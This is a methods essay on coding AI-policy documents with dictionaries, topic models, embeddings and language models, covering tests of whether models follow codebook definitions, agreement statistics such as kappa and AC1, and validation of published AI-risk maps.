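Dictionaries are transparent as well as cheap and repeatable. Loughran and McDonald could trace errors to words such as "vice" only because the Harvard list was public. They also point out that a researcher who uses someone else's list can't choose the words that produce a convenient result. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* provides Loughran and McDonald's own lists, with documentation and software for loading them.

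A word list is therefore a sensible choice for terms with one main meaning, such as "deepfake". It is also a useful baseline for a more expensive method. For a code such as "AI system security", however, the errors probably outweigh the convenience.

### Topics without a codebook

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents, without using a list or codebook. It treats each group as a topic and describes every document as a mixture of topics. People then look at the groups and name them.

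In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 1,804 state and federal bills for the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University. The bills were introduced between January 2023 and April 2025, and the team selected them mainly by keyword. The model produced 12 topics, which the team grouped by hand into seven clusters. The table shows some of the results.

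| Typical words of one topic | Cluster that contains the topic | A bill in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| member, task, force, appoint, AI, commission | AI Task Force | The ASSESS AI Act |
| patient, nursing, health, hospital, facility, certify | AI & Health | A Virginia bill on keeping a physician on duty in emergency departments |
| school, education, student, district, board, teacher | AI & Education | A Tennessee bill on school safety |
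| risk, high, deployer, developer, decision, consumer | Consumer Protection & System Regulation | A Georgia bill on discrimination by AI systems |

Only the first of these word groups includes "AI". The Virginia bill must contain at least one of the search terms, but its hospital vocabulary could put it in the health cluster even if AI is a minor detail. None of the 12 topics has "discrimination" among its six most typical words. The Georgia bill and an Oklahoma bill on algorithmic discrimination belong to two different topics in the consumer protection cluster, alongside bills on other subjects, so nobody could use the clusters to count bills on discrimination.

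The clusters give a quick overview, as the team intended, but it's easy to describe them too strongly. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, an article for Tech Policy Press by Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), reports almost 500 state bills "focused on generative AI". Yet a bill needed only a 25% probability for one topic to stay in the analysis. The cluster totals add up to 2,166 for 1,759 bills, so many bills were in more than one cluster.

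The same project also used word matching to find bills that copy from model legislation, a task that suits it much better. Pham and colleagues compared sentences of at least ten words by counting the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. They called a bill highly similar if at least ten sentences from the model legislation had a match of 80% or more in the bill. This largely reproduced a journalist's list of bills resembling a text that the software company Workday reportedly promoted, and added one from Oklahoma.

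Matching words is the right test for copied text, but it doesn't show that the bills do the same thing. For example, the sentences "A company may use an automated tool that rejects job applicants" and "A company may not use an automated tool that rejects job applicants" would easily pass the 80% threshold.

### Scores for similar meaning

Newer methods compare passages that may have no words in common. A language model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

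$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for how large their numbers are. A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 suggests that the passages are unrelated. The provision about customers' faces would probably score well against a definition of privacy, so this method can find a concept in a passage that doesn't use the usual words for it.

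*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to score AI policies on safety and security, national security, antitrust, civil and human rights, and industrial policy. It splits each document into overlapping 200-word pieces and compares every piece with 31 short definitions, such as one for incident reporting. The document's score on each definition comes from the piece that scores highest on it.

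Carvão and colleagues state that these scores don't show whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something. A law that makes developers test their models and one that excuses them from testing could therefore get similar scores. The instrument can help someone find passages about testing, but it can't count the laws that require testing.

It also separates subjects poorly. The 20 documents the team chose as models of safety and security policy scored higher on average for national security (54.7 out of 100) than for safety and security (53.3). Carvão and colleagues regard this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since protection from cyberattacks serves both aims. But part of the overlap comes from their own definitions, which include cybersecurity in both themes.

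The antitrust scores are harder to defend. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law about competition between online platforms, scored 50.31 on antitrust, while the AI provisions of a US defense authorization act scored 49.29. It isn't plausible that the two laws are almost equally concerned with monopolies. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can compress scores into a narrow range, and that keeping only the highest-scoring piece can exaggerate the importance of an isolated passage.

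They also had commercial language models score the same laws. DeepSeek's model gave the defense provisions a zero for antitrust, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the Digital Markets Act 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy. The team concludes that commercial models treat laws with several aims as if they had only one. This may be true of the Digital Markets Act, but for the defense provisions, zero seems more accurate than 49.29.

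### Four words that need a second look

Several common words in AI policy refer to a risk from AI in one provision and to something else in another. The examples in the table come from laws that the Emerging Technology Observatory quotes or describes, bills in Pham and colleagues' collection, and an older competition law that Carvão and colleagues used.

| Word | A use that concerns risks from AI | A use that concerns something else |
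|---|---|---|
| Security | An AI Security Center must develop guidance against techniques for defeating AI | The Secretary of Defense must evaluate cybersecurity products for mobile devices |
| Safety | An agency must review protections against AI-enabled biological attacks | Grants for smart-city technology should improve transportation safety |
| Discrimination | Companies must guard against discrimination by their AI systems (Georgia bill) | Sellers may not engage in certain kinds of price discrimination (Clayton Act) |
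| Assess | Companies must assess the impact of automated decisions (Algorithmic Accountability Act, proposed) | The Coast Guard must assess unmanned vessels for use in its missions |

When a provision mentions "security" or "safety", it helps to ask what the provision protects and from what. The AI Security Center protects AI systems from attackers. The provision on mobile devices protects phones, so it fits the MIT map's code for AI system security only if another part of it covers AI systems. It does fit AGORA's broader code for governing security. The transportation grants treat technology as a way to make travel safer, not as a danger.

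Searching for a longer phrase can reduce false matches for "discrimination". The phrase "algorithmic discrimination" excludes passages about price discrimination and the US military's Long Range Discrimination Radar, which distinguishes warheads from decoys. But it also misses bills that describe the same problem as "bias" or "disparate impact".

"Assess" is harder because careful readers can disagree about it. The Coast Guard clause in the defense authorization act for 2021 requires regular assessment of unmanned maritime systems and satellite tracking "for potential use". It also requires a report every two years on how these technologies affect, or could affect, the Coast Guard's performance of its missions.

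The Emerging Technology Observatory presents this clause as an example of an impact assessment, which it defines as a systematic prediction of an AI system's real-world consequences before deployment. The clause partly fits this definition because the required report has to cover potential effects. But the report also covers effects after deployment, and it focuses mainly on whether the technology is useful. The quoted text does not require an assessment of whether an unmanned vessel might hurt anyone.

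People rather than a machine assigned AGORA's codes, and this coding may be correct under a broad definition. But it affects how we should read the Observatory's finding that evaluations are among the most common strategies in AI laws passed by Congress. Some of those evaluations check AI for harm, while others resemble a buyer's comparison of products.

### The case of "governance failure"

The governance failure code, which the MIT team did not trust the model to apply, is especially prone to errors from matching words instead of meanings. Almost any AI law mentions regulation and oversight, so only a discussion of their failure distinguishes the documents that fit the code.

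In the October 2025 pilot, governance failure was one of the most covered risks, and CSET listed it first. On an older page of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative marked this result with an asterisk and published a note saying it distrusted the result. The current page has neither the asterisk nor the note, but it still lists governance failure among the five most covered risks, with only a general warning that governance-related language inflates the model's ratings.

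In September 2026, Hung and colleagues printed the rule that describing governance is not enough without describing its failure. Two invented provisions show the difference:

- "An oversight board shall review the agency's use of artificial intelligence every year." This has the vocabulary of governance but describes no failure, so it should not receive the code.
- "Inspectors lack the engineers they need to examine the systems they license." This describes a failure without using the words "governance", "regulation" or "oversight", so it should.

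In the same paper, the model still rates 267 of the 684 federal documents as mentioning governance failure, and the abstract lists governance among the risks that receive more attention than most. The paper recommends better validation of the model's ratings in general, but its methods section describes no separate check of the governance failure code.

The team's own distrust of the count is a good reason to doubt it, since the error they described would inflate it. Their distrust is much weaker evidence of how large the error is. Nobody has published a figure for how many of the 267 documents were wrongly coded, and some surely deserve the code. Bills often open with a statement that existing rules are inadequate, which is a valid mention of governance failure.

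We also can't tell whether the rule worked. The pilot covered a different set of documents, and the paper doesn't say whether the model's instructions already included the rule at that point. To measure its effect, we would need ratings of the same documents with and without the rule.

A model could also assign the code for a reason other than matching surface terms. It could understand what an oversight board is and conclude that the bill addresses governance failure by trying to prevent it. That would be a reasonable reading of "addresses", but under it nearly every law in the collection would receive the code. The remedy would then be a clearer codebook rather than a model that reads better.

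The ranking can still be tested without knowing the cause. Assuming the other counts are right and the model missed no true cases, seven wrong codes among the 267 would drop governance failure from second place to third, and 105 (39%) would push it out of the top five. Governance failure ranks first for good coverage, with 107 documents, and a reader would have to reject 35 of them to move it to second.

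## Testing whether a language model follows the codebook

A language model can avoid a word list's mistakes, but only if it applies the researchers' definitions. Its codes come out of a chain of steps:

1. Researchers write a codebook entry for each code.
2. A program joins the instructions, the entries and a document into one text, the prompt.
3. The model writes an output, such as "Label: RIOT", sometimes with an explanation.
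4. A second program, the parser, looks for a valid label in the output.
5. The parser stores the label, and researchers count the stored labels.

The parser that extracts labels from a model's output can affect the count. Halterman and Keith stored the first valid label in each output. One of their models coded a statement about education funding as "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". Under their rule this counts as welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. When their parser couldn't read an output, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, counted it as "conflict" in one of their two datasets. If a map of AI risks stored unreadable outputs as "not mentioned", it would undercount every risk.

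### Seven tests

Halterman and Keith used three existing codebooks, along with texts that people had already coded: news articles about US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and statements from party manifestos. They chose four open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card (Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama-8B and OLMo-7B) and designed seven tests, the first four of which don't need human codes.

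| Test | What the researchers do | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid labels | Check the output for a label from the codebook | Always use a listed label |
| 2. Definitions | Show the model a definition copied from the codebook | Return its label |
| 3. Examples | Show the model the codebook's own examples | Return their labels |
| 4. Order | Reverse or shuffle the categories | Give the same answers as before |
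| 5. Exclusions | Add a rule that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and add a sentence about elephants to the document | Reject the category only if both the rule and the elephants are there |
| 6. Generic labels | Replace the names with "LABEL_1", "LABEL_2" and so on | Choose by definition |
| 7. Swapped labels | Attach each name to a different definition | Follow the definition, not the name |

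The elephant test has four combinations, since the rule and the elephants can each be present or absent. A model that ignored the rule could still be right in three of them, so Halterman and Keith required correct answers in all four.

Halterman and Keith ran the tests on the Pakistan codebook. Three of the four models did well on the first three tests, but all four changed some answers when the order of the categories changed. They continued with Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, which did poorly on the elephant test. Both models also made more mistakes with generic or swapped labels than with the original ones, so they had been relying partly on the label names.

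A manual check of Mistral-7B's outputs found a clear case of surface-term matching. An article about a protest had the word "rally" in its first sentence, and the model coded the event as a rally, although it fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Separately, the model scored higher when given only the category names than when given both names and definitions.

### F1 scores and what training changes

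Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The coder in the earlier example of 500 documents had a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% for environmental harm, so its F1 is 0.67. For a codebook with several categories, researchers calculate F1 for each category and average the scores. Macro F1 weights every category equally, while weighted F1 gives more weight to common categories. In the example, the F1 for documents without the code is 0.97, so macro F1 is 0.82 and weighted F1 is 0.94. Weighted F1 can therefore be high even if the model is mediocre at the rare code the researcher cares about.

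The table shows the best weighted F1 scores from Halterman and Keith's two remaining models. Fine-tuning means training a model further on hand-coded examples.

| Codebook | Categories | Always choosing the most common category | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| US protests | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Manifestos | 142 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

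The gains from fine-tuning are large, especially for Pakistan, but they don't show that the models got better at following definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran the swapped-label test on the same three datasets before and after fine-tuning. In all six combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning made the models give the original human label more often, even though a different label was now correct under the codebook. It clearly increased their use of the new definitions in only one of the six. The models had mostly learned to reproduce earlier coders' labels. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly points out that scoring a model against human labels treats those labels as the target to reproduce.

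Mishra and colleagues also report how often models followed the swapped definitions without any fine-tuning. The remaining answers matched neither label or were invalid.

| Codebook | Mistral-7B: new definition | Mistral-7B: original label | Llama-3.3-70B: new definition | Llama-3.3-70B: original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
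| Manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Llama-3.3-70B is about ten times as large as Mistral-7B, but it still preferred the original labels. (Its figures come from a smaller test with only one rearrangement.)

The test is somewhat unfair, because a person who found "environmental harm" defined as hacking would probably assume it was a mistake and might also code by the name. Failing the test shows that names strongly influence the model's coding when they conflict with definitions, but not that the model ignores definitions when the two agree.

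A category's name and definition can also conflict by accident, as when Hung and colleagues mixed up the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. If the model received the swapped definitions, these results suggest it would have followed the names more often than the definitions. But the MIT team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than any in the table, so this is only a weak reason to trust the counts as printed.

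Outdated examples can cause the same problem. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions but left the old labels on the examples in the prompt, the models mostly failed to apply the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.40. Researchers who revise a definition in a risk codebook should therefore also relabel its examples.

### How newer models do

The scores above are history, because they come from open models that were available in 2024, but the tests themselves are still useful.

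Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, tested eight commercial models on manifesto statements that human coders had already sorted into 56 categories. The categories belong to seven broader domains, such as the economy or welfare. The full benchmark has 150,000 statements in 32 languages. Four cheaper models chose the exact category for 21% to 34% of them. Li and Fang then ran four stronger models on 30,000 of the statements:

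| Model | Exact category | Right domain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 30.9% | 53.1% |

Trained people don't do much better than the models. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit tested trained coders who, by Li and Fang's recalculation, matched the official coding on 47% of statements in a British text and 60% in one from New Zealand. The comparison is rough because the people and the models coded different texts, the models' benchmark includes unusually many statements from rare categories, and the models saw each statement without the text around it.

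The official codes also limit how well a model can score. The benchmark contains 590 groups of identical statements, each group from a single manifesto, and in 161 of them the human coders used more than one category. The context may justify some of these differences, but a model that sees only the statement can't match all the official codes.

The models might also do better with other settings. Li and Fang wanted to know what researchers could afford to run on large collections, so they used the models with little or no reasoning before the answer. More reasoning raised the exact accuracy of the four cheaper models by 0.8 to 13.6 percentage points. The prompt contained the category titles, some decision rules and eight examples rather than the project's full handbook, but attaching the handbook didn't help in early trials.

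Language models can choose the wrong category even when they are given the right domain. When Li and Fang gave the cheaper models the correct domain and listed only its categories, exact accuracy rose to between 50% and 55%. The wrong choice was often a close neighbour, such as "welfare state expansion" instead of "equality". A risk codebook with 24 subdomains in seven domains could have the same problem, so good results for domains wouldn't justify publishing counts for subdomains.

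### From short messages to long statutes

Other studies report much more favourable results. Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT, given only short descriptions of the categories, was better than their crowd workers at judging the relevance, stance, topic and framing of texts. In 2025 Petter Törnberg reported that language models outperformed even expert coders on political messages from social media.

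*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) provides newer evidence from 17,930 messages in conversations where a chatbot helped young adults plan their careers. Two people first coded 200 messages, and the team then chose a language model for each code by comparing the models' coding with theirs. The chosen model's kappa against the human answer key was between 0.81 and 0.97 on ten of the 11 codes for which the team reports it. This is strong evidence that current models can code short messages well.

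The answer key included only the cases on which both people agreed, which were 86% to 96% of all cases, depending on the code. Leaving out the disputed cases probably made the test easier. Of the 11 codes, only "insight" failed, with a kappa of 0.50. It was one of the two rarest codes. The mid-priced model used for most of the work also failed on the other rare code, "challenge", so the team used a more capable model for both.

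One reason such results may not carry over to AI risks in long laws is that a codebook adds little when the labels are familiar. In a study by He and colleagues, four small open models coded news reports of political events. A detailed codebook raised macro F1 from 0.893 to 0.914 when there were only two categories, cooperation and conflict, and from 0.457 to 0.633 when there were 15. A model may code "advice" well without the definition, but nothing in the name "environmental harm" indicates that the MIT taxonomy's definition doesn't cover AI's use in oil extraction.

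In He and colleagues' coding scheme, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one counts as a protest, and ending one counts as yielding. A model that codes by topic alone would give all three the same code. Laws pose a similar problem, because a few words can determine whether a section creates, delays or repeals a duty to report emissions.

A short provision is also difficult to find in a long law. Longer texts may make training less effective too. Halterman and Keith suspect this is why fine-tuning helped less with the protest articles, which typically had over 400 words, than with the other datasets. Newer models handle long texts better, but a high score on short messages doesn't measure this ability.

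*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicates political science studies with language models, but most of the original studies didn't publish their codebooks. The researchers had GPT-5.5 help draft new ones from the published articles, then checked and corrected them. Good results with a reconstructed codebook can't show whether a model would follow the one the original coders used.

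### Do commercial models flatten policies?

Carvão and colleagues gave six commercial models the same prompt, which asked them to score actual AI policies from 0 to 100 on 31 features. A score of 0 meant that the policy didn't address the feature, and 100 meant that the feature was a central focus with enforceable mandates. The team combined the features into five themes, then compared the results for five policies with the similarity scores from its own instrument.

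The commercial models usually gave one or two themes high scores and the others very low ones, while the instrument's scores were much closer together. Carvão and colleagues conclude that the commercial models "flatten" policies.

But this assumes that the instrument is right, and the team didn't have people score the five policies. The two kinds of score also measure different things. The instrument's scores stay within a narrow range, but a model that follows the prompt should give a zero whenever a policy doesn't address a feature.

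Colorado's AI Act, a law about discrimination by automated systems, shows the problem even more clearly than the defense provisions did. All six commercial models scored it zero for antitrust, while the instrument scored it 53.83, higher than the EU's Digital Markets Act or the Sherman Act (41.15), the founding law of American antitrust. The commercial models' scores are surely closer to correct here.

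The table of detailed national security scores also appears to contain copying errors. Three documents have the same six numbers, to two decimal places, but combining these numbers with the published weights gives the correct overall score for only one of them.

The commercial models may still have missed secondary themes. The prompt could include only 35,000 characters of each policy, or very roughly 5,500 words. The Digital Markets Act is many times longer and opens with a long preamble. If the team cut the Act off at that limit, the prompt contained none of its operative text. A low score for a secondary theme could then result from the missing text.

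The pattern also varies across models. Gemini 3 Pro scored the AI provisions of the 2026 defense act 71.25 for national security, 55 for safety and security, and 47.5 for industrial policy, so it did not limit them to a single theme. All six models gave their highest score to the expected theme for all five policies, so they seem able to identify a policy's main theme. To find out whether they miss the other themes, the team could compare their scores with AGORA's human codes. It has already matched 29 of AGORA's tags to its own themes, but it reports only a manual spot check of the instrument's results against those tags.

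### Wording, order and version

Small changes to the prompt can affect the codes even if the definitions stay the same. When Halterman and Keith rearranged the protest codebook into a standard format with separate definitions and clarifications, Llama-8B's F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.61. The same change did not improve coding of the manifestos. Li and Fang found that asking for the domain before the category raised exact accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

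The order of the categories also affects the models' answers. He et al. reversed the entries in their codebook, and 21.2% of the models' answers changed. Li and Fang reversed the categories within each domain for GPT-5.4-nano, one of the cheaper models, and 24.1% of its answers changed. Its accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

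They saw the same thing with temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 changed between 24% and 36% of the answers but never moved accuracy by more than one point. The totals in a map of AI risks could likewise stay nearly the same while the codes for many documents changed. That may be acceptable for someone who needs only the totals, but not for someone who looks up a particular bill. Fewer answers may change with a three-point rating than with a choice among 56 categories.

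A stronger model can make some errors more often. The manifesto codebook has separate categories for environmental protection and opposition to economic growth. The cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba put 38% to 51% of the anti-growth statements under environmental protection. Their stronger models did so for 60% to 64%, even though they were more accurate overall. A researcher who switched to a stronger model could therefore report growing attention to the environment when only the model had changed.

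Companies can update a model without changing its name, so researchers should record the exact version and the date. If they change models partway through a project, they need to recode some of the old documents with the new model before comparing results across years.

### When models agree with each other

Some researchers have several models code the same documents and trust the codes that the models agree on. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each give the wrong yes-or-no code to 20% of documents. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of documents. If they miscode the same documents, they will agree on every document and still be wrong about 20% of them.

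Models are likely to share mistakes, because many learn from similar texts and may associate the same ideas with a name such as "governance failure". *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) used three Claude models to code instruction files for AI programming tools. On categories from an earlier study, the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67 to 0.80, but with that study's human coders at only 0.46 to 0.52. In a separate check of 60 statements, the models chose the same broad subject as Zarzycki for only 43% to 50% of them.

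The models' agreement clearly overstated how well their codes matched a human reading. The human coders may have been wrong in some of these cases, though, and three models from one company are more likely to share mistakes than models from different ones. Disagreement between models is more informative. If a text has a single correct code, at least one of the models must be wrong, so disagreement is an easy way to find documents that a person should check.

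### A test sequence for a risk codebook

Researchers can adapt these tests for a codebook of AI risks. Most need only a few dozen short provisions, which researchers can write themselves so that the right answer is clear.

1. **Repeat the same run.** Code the provisions twice with identical settings. The share of codes that change is the baseline for the later tests.
2. **Check the basics.** Give the model each definition and example from the codebook and ask for the code. Read some of the raw outputs to make sure that the parser stores what the model wrote.
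3. **Change the order.** Reverse the list of risks, then shuffle it. If many more codes change than in the repeated run, the order is affecting the results.
4. **Hide the names.** Replace them with "RISK_1", "RISK_2" and so on, including wherever they appear in the instructions and examples. He and colleagues left some of the original names in place, so their own results from this test are hard to interpret.
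5. **Swap the names.** Attach each name to another risk's definition, and tell the model that the names are arbitrary and only the definitions count. It then has no reason to assume a typing error.
6. **Add an exclusion.** For example, add a rule that environmental harm doesn't cover data centers run by the government. Test it with one provision about a company's data center and one about a federal agency's, with and without the rule. Only the agency's provision should lose the code, and only when the rule is there.
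7. **Change the legal effect.** Write versions of a provision that require, encourage, delay and repeal the same duty, and check whether the codes change where the codebook requires it.
8. **Hide a provision in a long law.** Insert one relevant sentence near the beginning, middle or end of an act that otherwise doesn't address the risk. If the model finds it only near the beginning, coding the act section by section will probably work better.

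An item for the swapped-name test could look like this:

> **AI system security:** Harm from the energy use of data centers or from the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware.
> **Environmental harm:** Weaknesses in AI systems that attackers can exploit.
> **Provision:** "The operator of a data center that trains artificial intelligence systems shall reduce its carbon emissions by 5% each year."

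If the codebook is changed so that the name "AI system security" belongs to the definition about carbon emissions, a provision about those emissions should be coded "AI system security". A model that answers "environmental harm" has followed the name instead of the definition. If it assigns both codes, the name and the definition may both have influenced it. The model should also code the provision with the original codebook, since a failure there would show a problem unrelated to the change of names.

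The exclusion test matters most in everyday use, because almost every codebook has exclusions that make a code narrower than its name suggests, while few projects swap their labels. A model that fails the swapped-name test but applies the exclusions correctly may still be usable when the codes have sensible names. A model that doesn't apply the exclusions will count provisions that the researchers meant to leave out.

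Researchers should run the whole sequence again whenever they change the model, the prompt or the codebook.

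## Checking the codes against human judgement

A model can pass all these tests and still miscode real laws, because researchers write the test provisions to be short and clear. To find out how often a model is right about real documents, people have to read some of them in full and code them without its help.

### Running a validation study

For a codebook of AI risks, the work could go in this order:

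1. At least two people who didn't write the codebook practise on about 30 documents, and the team clarifies the rules they disagree about.
2. The team freezes the codebook, the prompt and the model version.
3. A computer draws a random sample from the documents that nobody has used so far, whether to write the codebook, adjust the prompt or practise.
4. The coders code the sample separately, without seeing each other's codes or the model's.
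5. The team calculates how often the coders agree, before they discuss anything.
6. A third person settles the disagreements, also without seeing the model's codes.
7. The team compares the model's codes with the settled ones, separately for each risk.

*Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which turns AI policy texts into rules that software can check, followed much of this order. Its raters began with 30 practice items, and the team edited the rubric wherever agreement was low. Two raters then coded each passage independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

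*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), which used a model to code software engineering papers, also froze its codebook before the model produced the final labels. Two people coded the same 100 papers without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The comparison included only 88 of these papers, because eight were not about AI and four lacked a complete set of labels from one coder. Researchers should report such losses, because a coder is more likely to leave a difficult document unfinished than an easy one.

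Hiding the model's codes from the people checking them affects the result. Someone who knows that the model gave a long bill a 2 for environmental harm will look for a sentence that justifies the 2, and may well find one. Someone who sees only what the model found also cannot notice what it missed.

In *Wording Matters* (2026), five AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, extracted 11,017 excerpts from 674 policies on generative AI in education and labelled each with one or more of nine rules. A researcher then assessed 320 of the excerpts. This is a reasonable test of precision, but it doesn't measure recall. That would require people to code complete policies, which *Wording Matters* rejects as too expensive. Reading the 20 policies in which the agents found nothing would be a cheaper start.

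For the same reason, the person who settles disagreements should not see the model's code, which could otherwise influence the answers used to judge the model. The published agreement figure should be the one calculated before the rulings, since Parikh's study showed how much rulings alone can raise it.

### Agreement on a rare code

Suppose two people code 100 documents for a rare risk:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
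|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 96% of the documents. But of the five documents in which at least one coder found the risk, they agree on only one.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa and differs only in how it estimates $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance. If the coders say yes to shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the documents, and $\pi$ is the average of the two shares, then:

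$$p_e^{\kappa} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \qquad\qquad p_e^{AC1} = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

In the example, all three shares are 0.03. Chance agreement is 0.9418 for kappa and 0.0582 for AC1, so kappa is 0.31 and AC1 is 0.96.

Kappa is calculated on the assumption that two coders who each say no 97% of the time would agree on most documents without reading them. Joint noes therefore add little to the score, which depends almost entirely on whether the coders say yes to the same documents. Gwet reasons that coders guess only when a document is hard. If nearly all the documents are plainly irrelevant, they rarely guess, so their joint noes are real agreement and should count.

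Both arguments make sense. When two people agree that a law on military recruitment has nothing to do with carbon emissions, their agreement is real, but the question was easy. In the table, each coder says yes to three documents and only the overlap changes. Positive agreement is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both coders, which is the same as the F1 score of one coder measured against the other.

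| Joint yeses | Lone yeses from each coder | Joint noes | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 94 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 95 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 96 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 | 67% |
| 3 | 0 | 97 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

AC1 is 0.94 even when the coders never agree on a single document that addresses the risk, so it is a poor guide for anyone who wants to count such documents. Kappa is more informative but unstable, since agreeing on one more such document raises it from 0.31 to 0.66. The best solution is to publish the four counts for every code, which take up little space and let readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

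### AGORA's test of its hand coding

In AGORA's reliability test, two pairs of people coded the same 21 documents. The test covered the whole procedure that produces the archive's codes, including the second person's review, which makes it more useful than testing annotators on their own. Each pair made 1,617 yes-or-no decisions, one for each of the 77 codes in each document.

Besides the AC1 of 0.83 (0.43 to 1 for individual codes), Arnold and colleagues report a second coefficient, Guilford's G, as 91.4, with a range from 71.4 to 1. The labels appear to be wrong. For yes-or-no codes, Guilford's G is twice the raw agreement minus one:

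$$G = 2p_o - 1$$

Raw agreement of 91.4% gives a G of 0.83, and raw agreement of 71.4% (15 of 21 documents) gives a G of 0.43. The figures labelled Guilford's G are therefore probably raw agreement, and those labelled AC1 are probably Guilford's G.

The true AC1 would then be higher than 0.83. AC1 equals G only for a code that coders apply to half the documents, and most of AGORA's codes are much rarer. At the time, the median document had eight of the 77 codes.

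Correcting the label would make the result look better, but it wouldn't change which decisions the pairs agreed on. AGORA's annotated documents had an average of 10.2 codes each. If the 21 test documents were typical, each pair assigned about 214 codes. The pairs disagreed on about 139 decisions, so they would have had about 145 codes in common, roughly two thirds of what each pair assigned. Kappa would be about 0.63 across all decisions. This is decent for 77 fairly abstract codes, but another pair of careful people might have left out about a third of the codes that the first pair assigned.

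The figures for individual codes are much less certain, because a code with a prevalence of 5% would appear in only about one of the 21 documents. If neither pair used a code, their agreement on it would be perfect however bad its definition was, so some codes with perfect scores may not have been properly tested. The lowest score, agreement on 15 of 21 documents, is also uncertain. The long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%, and the lowest of 77 scores is usually partly due to bad luck.

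### Six documents for 24 risks

Hung and colleagues write that the MIT pilot compared models with human reviewers on six documents to assess cost-effectiveness, reliability, and whether people and models generally agreed. They give no agreement figures, and neither does CSET's summary, which refers readers to the project's blog post for the methodology. Someone who reads only the study of 684 federal documents can't tell how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the reviewers, or how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

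Even excellent figures would reveal little about the rare risks. If a risk appears in 5% of documents, there is a 74% chance that none of six randomly chosen documents mentions it, in which case recall for that risk can't be measured.

Six documents yield 144 ratings, one for each document and risk, but probably few of these test whether the model can detect a mention. By the model's own ratings, the average federal document mentions only 3.8 of the 24 risks, so a model that always answered "not mentioned" would match those ratings 84% of the time. At the rates the model found, six documents would contain about two mentions of the nine rarest risks combined, which include environmental harm, AI pursuing its own goals and multi-agent risks. The map presents these risks as neglected, so missed mentions of them would do the most damage to its conclusions.

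This calculation assumes that the six documents were typical of the federal collection. They came from several US jurisdictions, and the team may have chosen documents that cover many risks. That would have given the reviewers more to compare, but the error rates might not hold for an ordinary section of a defense act.

The pilot was probably good enough for choosing a model, which was its main purpose. Six documents are enough to identify a model that is much worse than the others, but not to separate two good ones reliably. The winner's score also tends to overstate its performance, because it may have won partly by luck.

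In its summary of the April 2026 update, which the MIT team released with CSET, the newsletter Learn By Doing With Steven reports that the project has also changed its method since the pilot, replacing a five-point scale with the current three-point one and revising the prompts to make the model less overconfident. If so, the pilot tested a different scale and different prompts from those used for the current ratings. The new scale may well be more reliable, as the newsletter says, but the old comparison can't show this.

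The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses spot-checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool. This is a sensible way to develop a prompt, but the team shouldn't reuse the spot-checked documents to measure the model's accuracy, because the model will score better on documents where its developers have already corrected its mistakes.

### How many documents people need to read

Suppose people code 200 documents drawn at random from a collection in which 5% address a particular risk. The sample will contain about ten documents that address the risk, although it could easily contain as few as five or as many as 16. If it contains ten and the model finds eight, the model's estimated recall is 80%.

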